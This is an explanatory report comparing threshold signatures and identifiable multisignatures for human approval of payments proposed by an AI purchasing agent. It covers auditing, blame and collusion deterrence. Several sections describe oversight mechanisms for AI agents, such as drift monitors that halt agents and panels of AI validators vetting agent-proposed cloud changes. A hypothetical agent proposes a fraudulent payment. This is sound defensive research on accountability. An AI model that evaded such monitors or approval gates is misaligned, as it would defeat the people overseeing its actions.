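A Schnorr signature (R, s) takes 64 bytes, 32 for each part. FROST produces one such signature however many officers sign. Three separate signatures take 3 × 64 = 192 bytes, plus one byte for a bitmap that identifies which keys the gate should check. The ASM needs only one 64-byte signature and the bitmap, so identifying the approvers in a group this small takes one byte more than FROST.

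BLS signatures are even shorter, at 48 bytes on a common curve, although each public key then takes 96 bytes. They are also much slower than ECDSA, so the Monad blockchain uses BLS only for votes and timeouts, where it can combine many signatures into one, and uses ECDSA to authenticate messages.

With a MuSig2 tree, a trio supplies a 64-byte signature, its 32-byte combined key and up to four 32-byte hashes, for a maximum of 224 bytes. That maximum is more than three separate signatures would take, so the company would choose the tree for its privacy or its single signature check.

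The Schnorr version of TAPS has the longest signatures because each one includes an encrypted record and a proof about it. Boneh and Komlo give the size for n members as n + 4 curve points and 2n + 5 numbers. For five officers, that is 9 points of 33 bytes and 15 numbers of 32 bytes, or 777 bytes. The size depends on the whole group, including people who don't sign, and would be 2,232 bytes with 20 members. Boneh and Komlo expect most organizations to have fewer trustees than that. For large groups, their Bulletproofs version makes signatures about 40 times shorter.

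### The smallest possible record of who signed

In his 2019 talk, Poelstra suggested that a fixed-size signature could not identify which members of a large group had signed, using 500 signers out of 1,000 as his example. He called this "just an intuition", but a short counting argument proves it.

A record of b bits can take 2ᵇ different values. If two quorums produced the same value, nobody could tell them apart, so each possible quorum needs its own value. This explains the log₂ minimum given earlier, which is about 3.3 bits for the company, rounded up to 4, and 995 bits for Poelstra's example.

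If half the members must sign, a 64-byte signature is too short to identify the signers once the group reaches 517 people, even if it uses every bit to do so.

A bitmap for a group of 1,000 members takes 1,000 bits, which is close to the minimum when about half of them sign. When few members sign, a list of their positions is shorter. Recording three signers out of 1,000 takes at least 28 bits, and a list of three ten-bit positions takes 30.

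Boneh and Komlo note that a TAPS must be at least n bits long. It has to hide how many people signed, so the encrypted record must be long enough to encode any of the 2ⁿ subsets of the group's n members.

These minimums are small compared with the signatures. Chainlink, which supplies blockchains with outside data, argued for threshold signatures using the example of a report that any 2,000 of 2,500 observers could confirm. Separate Schnorr signatures would take 128,000 bytes. A BLS multisignature would take 361 bytes, including a 313-byte bitmap, but the gate would still have to add up 2,000 public keys.

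### Signing rounds and waiting for signers

When officers have separate keys, Ana can sign on Friday and Chloe on Monday. Most threshold schemes need the signers online at the same time, according to Blockdaemon's *Partial Signatures For Drop-In Replacement of MultiSig*, which advertises a product meant to remove this restriction. In FROST, if Chloe is on the list of signers and doesn't respond, the others must start again with new nonces. The company could collect the officers' decisions first and let their devices run FROST afterwards, so that only the devices have to be online together.

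NEAR One (2026), which develops software for the NEAR blockchain, measured FROST and two threshold ECDSA schemes on a laptop. It ran one real participant against recorded messages from the others, then estimated total network delay by multiplying the delay per round by the number of rounds. The table gives its results for groups that can tolerate 15 corrupt signers, with a delay of 100 milliseconds per round.

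| Scheme | Active signers | Total time | Data one participant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| FROST | 16 | 0.20 seconds | 3.8 kB |
| "Robust" ECDSA | 31 | 0.42 seconds | 18.7 kB |
| ECDSA based on oblivious transfer | 16 | At least 1.64 seconds | 2.1 MB |

FROST takes 0.20 seconds to sign, of which less than 2 milliseconds is computation and the rest is waiting for messages. All three schemes can do most of their work before the message to be signed is known, which leaves only one round of about 0.1 seconds afterward.

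The robust scheme is more efficient than the other ECDSA scheme but needs more signers, because most of them must be honest. It needs 31 signers to tolerate 15 corrupt ones. Similarly, the company would need all five officers' devices to tolerate two corrupt officers, so the scheme wouldn't suit a three-of-five rule.

### Mistakes during setup

Officers with separate keys can each generate their own key alone. Officers who share a key without a trusted dealer have to run a joint protocol to generate it, and mistakes in the protocol's software can be serious. *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, disclosed a flaw in several implementations of FROST and threshold ECDSA.

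In the affected protocol, each participant is supposed to contribute a random polynomial of degree t − 1, and the sum of these polynomials determines the shares. One dishonest participant could secretly raise the number of shares needed to sign by contributing a polynomial of higher degree. If Eli contributed a polynomial of degree 5, the group would need six shares, but the company has only five officers. Any money it had already sent to the new key would be stuck.

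### Refreshing private key shares

A thief might steal one officer's share every month and have enough to sign payments after three months. In proactive refresh, the officers defend against this by regularly changing their shares while keeping the same public key.

In the earlier three-holder example, the shares 10, 2 and 5 lie on the line 7 + 3z, and arithmetic wraps round at 11. To refresh the shares, the holders choose a random line that is zero at z = 0, such as 5z, and each holder adds its value at their own position to their share. The shares become 4, 1 and 9, which lie on 7 + 8z, so the key is still 7. A thief who stole holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one would compute 2·10 − 1 = 19, which wraps round to 8 instead of 7. In practice, every holder contributes a random line so that nobody knows the total, and everyone deletes their old share.

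The holders can also use a new polynomial to give shares to a different set of people. RadFi's *FROST Multisig* describes a Bitcoin service with five signers, any three of whom can approve. The service replaced an identifiable Bitcoin multisignature with FROST. One benefit RadFi lists is that it can replace or remove signers without disrupting the wallet.

However, removing people this way only works if they or their colleagues have deleted the old shares. If Ana, Ben and Chloe leave the company and each has kept a share from the same period, they can still approve payments together. The gate can't reject their signatures, because its public key hasn't changed. If they had separate keys, the gate could take those keys off its list.

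### Refreshing keys that identify their owners

An officer with a separate key can't change it unless the gate also changes the matching public key. A thief who copies Dev's secret key can sign as Dev for as long as the gate accepts that key. Boneh and colleagues say that custody services, which hold digital assets for clients, currently respond by generating new keys and registering the new public key, and that the expense limits how often they do this.

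Combining the keys doesn't help. In the earlier multisignature example, Ana, Ben and Chloe have the secret keys 3, 9 and 4. They could add 5, 8 and 9 to their keys, respectively, without changing their total, because those changes add up to 22, which wraps round to 0. But Ana and Ben also sign with Dev, and that trio's total would change unless Dev's key changed by as much as Chloe's. Comparing other trios in the same way shows that all five keys would have to change by the same amount. Three equal changes add up to zero only if each is zero, so the officers can't refresh their keys without changing at least one of the ten totals.

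Boneh and colleagues designed the first ATS schemes that allow a refresh without changing the public key. They present three approaches:

1. Each possible quorum has its own shared key, which its members can refresh among themselves. This suits the company, where each officer would hold a share of six keys, but not a group with billions of possible quorums.
2. Modified Schnorr and BLS schemes have signatures as short and nearly as fast to check as the ordinary versions. They provide a weaker guarantee against framing.
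3. A two-level scheme handles large groups with the stronger guarantee. At the start of each period, the members generate new ATS keys, and all of them sign the new ATS public key with a refreshable group key. The gate stores only the group's public key. Every approval includes the current ATS public key, the group's signature on it and the quorum's signature on the message.

The weaker guarantee protects Dev if the thief never obtains any of his keys and he never signs the payment. The stronger one still protects the officers even if the thief has stolen every officer's key at some point. To forge a payment in the names of Ana, Ben and Dev, the thief must get a key or a signature on that payment from each of them within a single period. A thief who steals all three keys in one period can keep signing in their names after later refreshes, because the gate can't check when a signature was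 made.

All members have to be online for each refresh. With FROST, any three officers can compute a new share for a colleague who returns from holiday. An accountable scheme can't allow this, because colleagues who could compute her new key could also use it to frame her. Boneh and colleagues leave open the problem of how to refresh when members are absent.

A company that runs its own gate may not need these schemes, because it can replace a public key on the gate's list whenever it likes, provided it keeps the old keys and their dates so auditors can check old approvals. Refreshing without changing the public key is more useful when the key is on a blockchain or in software that other organizations run.

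### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Someone with a large quantum computer could forge Schnorr, ECDSA and BLS signatures. NIST's main replacement is ML-DSA, standardized in FIPS 204. Signatures in its smallest version, ML-DSA-44, are 2,420 bytes each, so three officers signing separately would produce 7,260 bytes. A single threshold signature in the standard format would save 4,840 bytes per approval, compared with 128 bytes for Schnorr.

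Threshold ML-DSA is hard to build because the scheme depends on its secret numbers staying small, while Lagrange coefficients can be very large. One earlier method masks them with much larger random numbers. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) puts the resulting signatures at about 17 kB, roughly five times the standard size. They are larger than three separate signatures combined and do not fit the standard format.

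Newer schemes avoid that problem. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) presents a threshold scheme that supports any number of signers and produces signatures that unmodified ML-DSA software can verify. One version needs a single round once the message is known but relies on a secure enclave. The other needs two rounds and an honest majority.

Kao and Chang also proved a limit on a class of standard-compatible schemes in which the signers add up their random nonces and the signature reveals the sum. An ordinary ML-DSA nonce is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, but a sum of several tends towards the middle, like the total of several dice. Each signature therefore leaks a little about the key. At the medium security level, ML-DSA-65, an attacker could recover the key after about a billion (2³⁰) signatures. A company that approved 20 payments a day would never get near that number, but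 a server that signed 1,000 times a second would reach it in less than two weeks.

Checking these signatures is expensive on Ethereum, which measures computation in units called gas and charges users for it. *Gas per Secure Bit* reports that a full ML-DSA-65 check took 68.9 million gas, or 1.5 million when some of the work was done in advance. Three separate signatures would need three checks and a threshold signature only one, which would save about 138 million gas without the advance work and 3 million with it.

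### What two blockchain networks chose

Wormhole, which carries messages between blockchains, uses separate signatures. It has 19 operators called Guardians, and 13 of them must sign each message. At 64 bytes each, the signatures take 832 bytes, although 15 bits would be enough to record which 13 signed.

In documentation updated in July 2026, Wormhole says that the cost of checking signatures grows with the number of signers, which it calls Guardians, so it had to choose the size of the group deliberately. It rejected threshold signatures because few blockchains support them and because it considers them expensive and complex to check. It may adopt them later to allow more Guardians.

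Those objections make sense for schemes that need a special check, but not for threshold ECDSA, which produces ordinary ECDSA signatures. THORChain, a cryptocurrency exchange that also works across blockchains, chose threshold ECDSA partly because multisignatures work differently on different blockchains. Wormhole chose its design for compatibility and cost, but the design also gives it a record of which Guardians signed.

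Axelar, another network that connects blockchains, has moved away from threshold signatures. When Axelar released its signing software to the public, it was using both designs and described threshold protocols as a way to save fees and space. The current README for *tofn*, Axelar's signing library, says developers removed the threshold ECDSA code because the network doesn't use it. It also warns that the old code has known vulnerabilities. Neither statement explains why Axelar stopped using threshold signatures.

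Axelar's *Multisig contract* describes the current design, in which each participant signs with a separate key. A program on Axelar's blockchain checks that the signer belongs to the authorized group and stores each signature under the signer's address. To register a public key, participants must sign their own address with the matching secret key, so they can't register someone else's public key.

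Axelar's operators must also replace their keys periodically in case an attacker is breaking into their machines one after another, according to Axelar's *Security & Bug Bounty*. Proactive refresh addresses the same threat.

### When people are the slowest part

A company with its own gate would need little storage for signatures. If the gate handled 1,000 approvals a day, a year of FROST signatures would take 23 MB and a year of TAPS signatures 284 MB. Three ML-DSA-44 signatures per approval would take 2.6 GB a year.

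*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes the same choice for a gate that checks actions proposed by a language model controlling a robot. The gate can run one check per supervisor or use a single threshold signature, which needs more setup. Chepuri and Srivastava expect post-quantum signatures to be small compared with the images and prompts the system already handles, except on slow robot links.

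Chepuri and Srivastava suggest that the longest delay may be waiting for supervisors to respond, and recommend measuring that wait separately from computing time. If the third officer takes ten minutes to approve a payment, the wait is 3,000 times as long as NEAR One's estimate for FROST. Some blockchain operators wait days for their approvers to sign an upgrade, and Arbitrum's *BoLD upgrade playbook for multisig and security council chains* is a guide for them.

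A faster signature scheme would do little to reduce such delays. Chepuri and Srivastava propose letting supervisors approve a class of low-risk actions in advance for one mission. Supervisors would still have to respond each time for high-risk actions, because each approval would expire and cover only one robot, one version of the mission and a specific set of actions.

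## Auditing and assigning blame for AI-initiated actions

Suppose the company has paid the $4 million and the supplier turns out not to exist. The purchasing agent proposed the payment at 9:10, and Ana approved it at 9:40. Dev refused at 10:05 because the supplier's address was a car park. Ben approved at 11:15 and Chloe at 16:30, while Eli was on holiday. An investigator would want to know why Ben and Chloe approved the payment after Dev refused, and whether they knew he had. The signature on the payment can show at most that Ana, Ben and Chloe approved it.

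### What an investigator needs

After a harmful action, an investigator needs to establish six things:

1. The exact action. The officers should sign the instruction that the gate will carry out, including the payee, the bank account and the amount. If they sign only "pay invoice 4417", they may later dispute which account they approved.
2. The evidence each officer saw. This means the actual screen, with the agent's own explanation kept apart from facts that came from other systems.
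3. Who approved.
4. Who refused, and why.
5. When each step happened. If Chloe approved a thirty-page proposal four seconds after opening it, she probably didn't read it.
6. The rule in force. The investigator needs to know how many approvals it required, who could give them, and who last changed it. FROST signatures don't reveal t, so this information has to come from the records of the key's setup.

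European payment rules already require something like the first item. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports that these rules tie the code that approves a remote payment to one amount and one payee. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid.

The second item is harder to prove. Anyone with Chloe's public key can verify that her device signed a particular payment. But as Kodathala and colleagues point out, the signature doesn't show that she saw the payment unless the software that drew her screen displayed it accurately. A passkey, the kind of signing key that phones use for logging in, signs data without displaying it.

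Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, describes a record that covers much of the list, although nobody has fully built the system yet. A program separate from the agent holds the agent's keys and writes an entry whenever it signs or refuses a request. The entry records the agent, the person whose authority it was using, the action, the target and the outcome, including any refusal by a human approver. Each service the agent contacts receives the latest hash of the log, so an administrator can't rewrite old entries without being detected. The agent's software can report other actions, such as file edits, but the log labels those reports as coming from the agent's side. Ganesan doesn't mention recording what the approver saw.

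### The same payment under four designs

The table shows what the signature and any log can establish about the fraudulent payment.

| Design | What the auditor can conclude | What the insurer can conclude | Evidence that Dev and Eli were not in the quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FROST alone | Any of ten trios could have signed | The same | None |
| FROST with a separate log | Ana, Ben and Chloe approved, if the log has an entry | The same, if the entry contains their personal signatures | The log entry, if there is one |
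| TAPS | Ana, Ben and Chloe approved, once the holders of the tracing key cooperate | The same, if the tracer proves that it decrypted correctly | The traced signature |
| Identifiable multisignature | Ana, Ben and Chloe approved | The same | The signature itself |

In each case, "approved" means that someone used the officer's key.

If the three officers made an honest mistake, the choice of design may hardly matter. The auditor asks who approved the payment, and the officers say that they did. With FROST and a log, the auditor can also check their answers against a written record.

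The designs differ more when someone lies. Suppose Chloe denies approving, but Ana and Ben say she did. With FROST alone, the auditor has only their conflicting accounts. Her personal signature in a log would settle whether her key was used, but a corrupt quorum could have skipped the log unless the gate requires a log entry before paying. A TAPS or an identifiable multisignature would settle whether her key was used without needing a log.

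None of the four signatures records Dev's refusal, because an officer who refuses doesn't produce a partial signature. The company could ask Dev to sign a refusal with his personal key and keep a copy. It could also program the gate to show earlier refusals to everyone who hasn't yet decided. Chloe would then have seen his objection more than six hours before she approved, and the investigator would know she had the chance to read it.

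### Signing the evidence together with the decision

Kodathala and colleagues read the programming interfaces of ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents and pauses them for approval, and found that none produces an approval record that a third party can verify. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes such a record, the Accountability Proof Block, for cases where an agent has stopped and needs a person to decide what happens next.

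In Fernandez's system, a monitor compares the agent's behavior with a fixed baseline and halts the agent if it drifts too far. Some halts clear up automatically. If the drift persists, the system isn't allowed to change its own baseline, so a person must let the agent resume, refuse, or approve a new baseline. The block that records this decision has three parts:

1. The system's evidence consists of a hash of the baseline, the drift score, the time, a unique event number, a hash of the agent's activity log and the cause of the halt.
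2. The human decision consists of the person's identity, the choice they made, their reason and the scope of the decision.
3. The person's signature covers both of the other parts.

The system can't forge the person's decision because it doesn't have their key. If the person later attached the decision to different evidence, the signature would no longer be valid.

For important decisions, Fernandez lets an organization require signatures from k of n registered people, as in t-of-n approval. Each person signs the same evidence and decision with a separate key, and the verifier counts each person once. This is the trivial scheme from the Bitcoin example, so the signatures still identify who approved the decision.

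The block can record a refusal, but the group version handles disagreement badly because everyone signs one shared decision with one shared reason. If the company required three signatures, a refusal signed only by Dev would not be a valid block. If he submitted it after the others' approval, the verifier would also reject it for reusing the event number. The company would have to keep a lone refusal somewhere else.

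Fernandez tested the software with simulated agents and scripted decisions. Ten 1,000-step runs produced 3,812 halts in total. Automatic recovery resolved 2,012 of them, and signed blocks resolved the other 1,800. Under the default settings, the script let the agent resume every time. Under stricter settings, it allowed 1,037 resumptions, refused 727 and ordered 36 new baselines.

In another test, Fernandez took 200 valid blocks and tampered with or misused each in nine ways, such as altering the evidence, substituting another person's name or resubmitting the block six minutes later. The verifier caught all 1,800 attempts. The test of group decisions ran 1,000 events in each of seven situations, with up to three signers. The verifier accepted every complete set of signatures and rejected every set that had too few signers, a forged signature or the same signer twice.

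These results show that the program checks signatures correctly, but not whether people would make good decisions with it, since no people took part. Real supervisors might also exceed a time limit that the scripts didn't. With the test settings, the single-signer version rejects a block if the evidence is more than five minutes old, so it would reject the decision of a supervisor who spent ten minutes reading. The group version omits this check.

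The log links its blocks with a hash that depends on a secret key. The software detected all 500 alterations that Fernandez tried, but an administrator who has the key could delete a block and recompute the rest of the chain, so an insurer would want its own copy of each block.

Fernandez acknowledges that the block can't stop a supervisor from signing a malicious decision. The block also records what the system reported, which may differ from what the supervisor saw.

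### Recording how each AI validator voted

Sometimes the approvers are AI systems too. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a panel of AI validators to check changes that AI agents request to cloud computing systems, such as deleting old backups or opening a firewall. The validators use different language models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They can read information about the system but can't change anything.

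Each validator signs a vote record that contains its vote, a confidence score, its reason, hashes of the proposal and the evidence, and its identity and role. An approval counts in proportion to the validator's weight and its confidence, which the control system adjusts using past accuracy. For example, if two validators with a weight of 1 approve with confidence 0.9 and 0.7, their approvals total 1.6, which meets a threshold of 1.5. Riskier changes need a higher total, and validators in critical roles can veto a change by rejecting it with high confidence.

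The system combines the validators' BLS signatures into one. Unlike the officers in the earlier BLS example, the validators sign different records, so the gate has to match each public key to its own message. For three validators with records m₁, m₂ and m₃, it checks that

pair(σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃, G) = pair(H(m₁), P₁) · pair(H(m₂), P₂) · pair(H(m₃), P₃)

If someone changes the third validator's rejection to an approval, m₃ changes and the check fails. Combining seven 48-byte signatures into one saves 288 bytes, but the gate still needs all seven vote records and must compute eight pairings.

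This design keeps a record of dissenting votes. The gate reruns the procedure that selected the panel, then requires a signed record from every member, including those who voted against the change. A dishonest coordinator therefore can't omit a rejection the way it could omit Eli's signature from an ordinary BLS multisignature. The company could record Dev's refusal the same way, but requiring a response from all five officers would have delayed every payment until Eli returned from holiday.

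He and Yu tested the panel on 500 scenarios, which they generated from templates and labeled themselves. They used 100 to calibrate the system and excluded ambiguous ones from the main results, leaving 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes. They ran each five times. A single agent checking its own proposals approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%, or about two of 600 trials. The panel also rejected fewer of the safe changes, 3.1% compared with the single agent's 8.7%.

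Using different models seems to have been essential. A panel of the same size that used only one model approved 21% of unsafe changes, slightly more than the single agent. In a simulation where the diverse panel's members tended to fail together, its error rate rose to 8.4%. He and Yu didn't measure how safely human reviewers would handle the same proposals, and their scenarios didn't include payments.

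Knowing how each validator voted helps operators repair the system. If one validator keeps approving dangerous changes, they can reduce its weight or replace its model. They also need to record the exact model version, because a provider may change the model without changing its name.

Legal blame has to reach a person, such as whoever chose the model or set the approval threshold. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls the link between an AI's action and a human principal "thin" identity. It argues that the law needs this link before it can hold the right person liable, although that person may turn out not to be at fault. A validator's signature provides the link only if the registry of validators also records who is responsible for each validator.

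### Human Delegation Provenance

An agent that receives a task from a person often passes parts of it to other agents. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol to keep the final action linked to the person's permission. The protocol records the permission in a token, a small signed file that names the person and describes what they authorized. Each agent that passes the task on adds an entry, and each entry's signature also covers all the earlier ones. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole chain offline.

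In version 0.1, the issuer's key signs every entry. As Dalugoda notes, an entry therefore proves that the issuer recorded a step, but not that a particular agent took it. The names of human approvers are similarly limited as evidence if the company issues every token with one key, because the company could issue a token in Chloe's name. Each officer would need a separate key for the record to convince an insurer.

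When several people must approve an action, they issue tokens one after another. Ana would issue the first token, Ben would issue one that refers to Ana's, and Chloe would issue one that refers to Ben's. The three tokens show who approved and in what order. Tokens expire after 24 hours by default, so if Ana approved on a Friday and Chloe signed the following Monday, Ana's token would already have expired.

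For version 0.2, Dalugoda plans to let people approve simultaneously using "threshold signature schemes", but doesn't specify whether the signature will identify them. FROST would fit that description, but its signature wouldn't identify the approvers, even though the protocol's purpose is to show which human authorized an action. An ATS signature would identify them. The officers could also sign the same token separately, which would let them approve in any order without a threshold scheme.

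### When the law requires names

The EU's AI Act places a narrow duty on some organizations to record who checked an AI system's output. The duty covers remote biometric identification systems, which can recognize people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organization may not act on an identification from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Under paragraph 3(d) of the European Commission's *Article 12*, the system's log must make it possible to identify those people.

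The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. Because the logging duty refers to the two-person check, there may be nobody to name in the log when the exception applies.

Neither duty is in force yet. High-risk systems of this kind would have had to comply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and postponed the deadline. Under the amended *Article 113*, *Article 12* takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification.

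A FROST signature alone wouldn't identify the two people, but pairing it with a log of their names might satisfy the Act, which doesn't require them to sign anything. It is less clear whether an encrypted record would be enough if the organization needed outside keyholders to open it. The company's purchasing agent doesn't identify people from biometric data, so these duties don't apply to it.

Another EU law, the eIDAS Regulation of 2014, distinguishes a person's electronic signature from an organization's electronic seal. An advanced electronic signature must identify a human signatory and be uniquely linked to that person. The signatory must be able, with a high level of confidence, to keep sole control of the signing data, and any later change to the document must be detectable. An advanced electronic seal has similar requirements but identifies a legal person, such as a company.

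A FROST signature under the company's key is closer to a seal, because it shows that the company approved the payment. It can't be Chloe's advanced signature, since nobody can identify her from it. A signature made with her own key could meet the definition if the company had a reliable way to link the key to her.

In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 sets rules for electronic records and signatures that drug makers and other firms keep under Food and Drug Administration requirements. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Each signature must belong to one individual, and nobody else may reuse it.

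The requirement to state a signature's meaning would be useful outside the drug industry. Ben might have checked only that the $4 million was in the budget, while Chloe assumed that he had checked the supplier. If each had signed a statement of what they had reviewed, Chloe would have known before approving that nobody had checked the supplier, and the investigator would have known it later.

### When the named approver becomes the scapegoat

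A record of names can make it too easy to blame the people on it. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how, when an automated system fails, people blame a human operator who had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

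One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made mistakes, but Elish argues that the automation had also left them poorly prepared to take over.

Chloe could be in a similar position. Suppose the company sends her forty proposals a day, the agent writes the summaries, and the screen doesn't show Dev's refusal. He and Yu warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour become careless. Chloe's signature proves that she approved the payment, while the people who bought the agent, designed the screen and set her workload haven't signed anything. An unforgeable signature makes it harder for her to deny her part in the payment, but it doesn't show how small that part was.

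This is a serious objection to a record that contains only names, but a weaker argument for hiding the names. If they were hidden, the company could still blame Chloe, and Dev and Eli would lose the evidence that clears them.

A better response is to record more of what led to the approval. The gate could store the screen it sent to each officer, and the officer's device could sign a hash of that screen together with the payment. The log could include refusals as well as approvals. Administrators could sign every change to the screen, the approval rule and the list of officers, and the agent's supplier could sign a statement of which model version was running.

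The 2026 proposals already include parts of this. He and Yu put the version of the voting rule and its thresholds in the proof that the gate checks. Fernandez requires a signed decision before anyone can change the list of authorized people.

The AI Act also places duties on people other than the approver. Under Article 14, the supplier of a high-risk system must provide it in a way that lets its overseers understand its limitations, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Even where the Act doesn't apply, an investigator could ask whether the company gave Chloe a realistic chance to do these things.

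If the stored screen described the fake supplier as an existing one with a contract on file and didn't mention Dev's refusal, the investigator would have good reason to look at where the agent got the supplier information and who decided to leave refusals off the screen. If the screen showed Dev's objection in full and Chloe approved four seconds later, the same kind of record would count heavily against her.

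The company might still stop its investigation once it had three names, especially if the rest of the record embarrassed its management. Chloe would be best protected if the company's insurer or a regulator held a copy of the full record that the company couldn't alter or withhold.

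## Identifying and punishing approvers who collude

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe knew that the supplier was fake and planned to split the $4 million. Micali and colleagues argue that guaranteed anonymity encourages this kind of fraud, and a simple model shows when they would be right.

### A model of deterrence

Let q be the probability that the company discovers the fraud, and F the cost of punishment to one officer, including repaying the money and losing the job. An officer who cares only about money joins if their share of the proceeds exceeds the penalty they expect. Here each conspirator would receive about $1.33 million. Suppose F is $5 million.

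If the signers can be identified from the approval, each conspirator expects to lose qF. The fraud stops being worthwhile once q exceeds about 27%, because 27% of $5 million is $1.35 million.

If the officers use a private threshold signature and the company punishes only people whose part it can prove, the signature exposes them to no expected penalty. Doubling F or discovering every fraud wouldn't change that, because the company still couldn't use the signature to prove who signed.

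The company could instead punish all five officers. The table compares the three policies when q is 30%.

| Policy | Ana, Ben and Chloe each expect to lose | Dev and Eli each expect to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature names signers, individual proof required | $1.5 million | Nothing |
| Signature hides signers, individual proof required | Nothing | Nothing |
| Signature hides signers, everyone punished | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

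Punishing everyone may deter the conspirators less than the table suggests. Suppose Chloe knows that Dev would take her place. The fraud will happen whether or not she joins, and she will face the same penalty either way, so she might as well take a share of the money. If the signature named its signers, she could avoid the penalty by refusing. But a group penalty also gives honest officers a reason to watch their colleagues, which might raise q.

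Punishing every officer who probably signed doesn't work either, because the company would punish all five. Each officer belongs to six of the ten possible trios, so without other evidence, each has a 60% chance of having signed.

In practice, investigators also have emails and bank records. If these identify a conspirator in half of the frauds the company discovers, each conspirator in the example expects to lose $750,000 even when the signature doesn't show who signed, which is still less than their share of the money. A signature that shows who signed would make identification almost certain, although an officer could still claim that someone had stolen their key.

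Naming conspirators deters fraud much less if the company rarely discovers it. If q is only 10%, each named conspirator expects to lose $500,000 but still expects a net gain. In this model, anonymity does encourage fraud, as Micali and colleagues argue, but removing it deters much fraud only if the company audits its payments well.

### When two approvals contradict each other

Sometimes the signatures alone prove that someone broke the rules. Suppose no officer may approve the same invoice for payment to two different accounts, and the auditor finds a valid approval for each account. Any two groups of three officers out of five share at least one member, so at least one officer must have signed both approvals. If the company required four signers, at least three officers would have signed both, because two groups of t signers out of n share at least 2t − n members.

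When approvers have separate keys, the auditor compares the two lists of signers. If Ana, Ben and Chloe signed one approval and Chloe, Dev and Eli signed the other, Chloe broke the rule. The other four may have acted honestly, since each saw only one version. The insurer can check this without trusting the company's logs.

With FROST, the auditor can prove that somebody approved both payments but can't tell who. It could have been any of the five.

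### What consensus protocols reveal about cheating

Blockchains and other shared records rely on the same overlap. In a consensus protocol, a group of computers called replicas vote on each new entry. Many protocols use 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate up to f corrupt ones, and require 2f + 1 votes to accept an entry. Any two quorums, or sets of 2f + 1 replicas, then share at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 replicas.

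If at most f replicas are corrupt, at least one of the shared replicas is honest and won't vote for two conflicting entries, so they can't both pass. With more than f corrupt replicas, both can pass, and an investigator will want to know which replicas cheated.

*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies what the investigator can prove. Its definition of forensic support applies when two honest replicas have accepted conflicting values and the number of corrupt replicas is above f but no higher than a stated maximum. The investigator must be able to use message records from a specified number of honest replicas to prove the guilt of at least a specified number of corrupt ones. The proof must convince outsiders who make no assumption about how many replicas are honest.

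The table gives the results for several protocols, some of them in more than one variant.

| Protocol | Forensic support | Maximum corrupt replicas | Honest replicas' records needed | Culprits proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures, HotStuff-view, VABA | Strong | 2f | 1 | f + 1 |
| HotStuff-hash | Medium | 2f | f + 1 | f + 1 |
| HotStuff-null | None | f + 1 | 2f | 1 |
| PBFT with authentication codes, Algorand | None | f + 1 | 2f | 0 |

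The last two rows describe the best case for an investigator, in which only the minimum number of replicas needed to cause a conflict are corrupt and every honest replica provides its records. Even then, the investigator can prove at most one replica guilty. No protocol in the table supports proof of guilt when more than 2f replicas are corrupt, since they could form a quorum by themselves.

All of these protocols work correctly while no more than f replicas are corrupt, so users wouldn't notice any difference between them in normal operation. The three HotStuff variants differ in only one field of the voting message. The field matters because replicas can cheat without voting twice in the same round. They can help pass one value, then vote for a conflicting one in a later round as if they had never committed to the first.

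To prove this, the investigator has to show which earlier certificate the replicas relied on when they cast the later vote. In HotStuff-view, each vote includes that certificate's round number, so the votes are enough. In HotStuff-hash, each vote includes only a hash of the certificate, so the investigator also has to find the message that contained the certificate. In HotStuff-null, votes include neither, and corrupt replicas can refuse to hand over the message.

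### Why authentication codes prove nothing to outsiders

One variant of PBFT saves computing time by using message authentication codes (MACs) for votes instead of signatures. A MAC is a short tag that the sender computes with a secret key shared with the recipient. The recipient checks the tag by recomputing it, so the recipient could also have made it.

Sheng and colleagues prove that this variant has no forensic support by describing two situations that look identical to an investigator. In the smallest case, f is 1 and there are four replicas, P, Q, R and X. P and X say that value A passed with votes from P, R and X. Q and R say that value B passed with votes from Q, R and X. There are two possible explanations:

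1. P and X are corrupt. X voted for both values, and they fabricated R's vote for A.
2. Q and R are corrupt. R voted for both values, and they fabricated X's vote for B.

The investigator receives the same records either way, so any rule for choosing culprits would sometimes convict an honest replica. If the votes were signed, nobody could have fabricated them, and the records would prove that R and X both voted twice.

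Saved FROST partial signatures have a similar weakness, because three officers can fabricate a fourth officer's.

Sheng and colleagues also had to replace the threshold signatures that HotStuff and VABA use to compress votes. These signatures hide who voted, so an investigator with two conflicting certificates couldn't tell who had voted for both. They assumed multisignatures with bitmaps instead. If the two certificates have the bitmaps 1110 and 0111, the second and third replicas signed both. Sheng and colleagues accept that this may increase the amount of data the replicas send.

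Some protocols for networks with reliable message delivery tolerate f corrupt replicas out of only 2f + 1. Sheng and colleagues prove that an investigator can never identify more than one culprit in such a protocol, even with the records of every honest replica. The company's three-of-five rule has the same proportions, with f = 2, and two contradictory approvals may also share only one signer. Requiring four approvals would expose more of the officers who sign both, but two absent officers could then block every payment.

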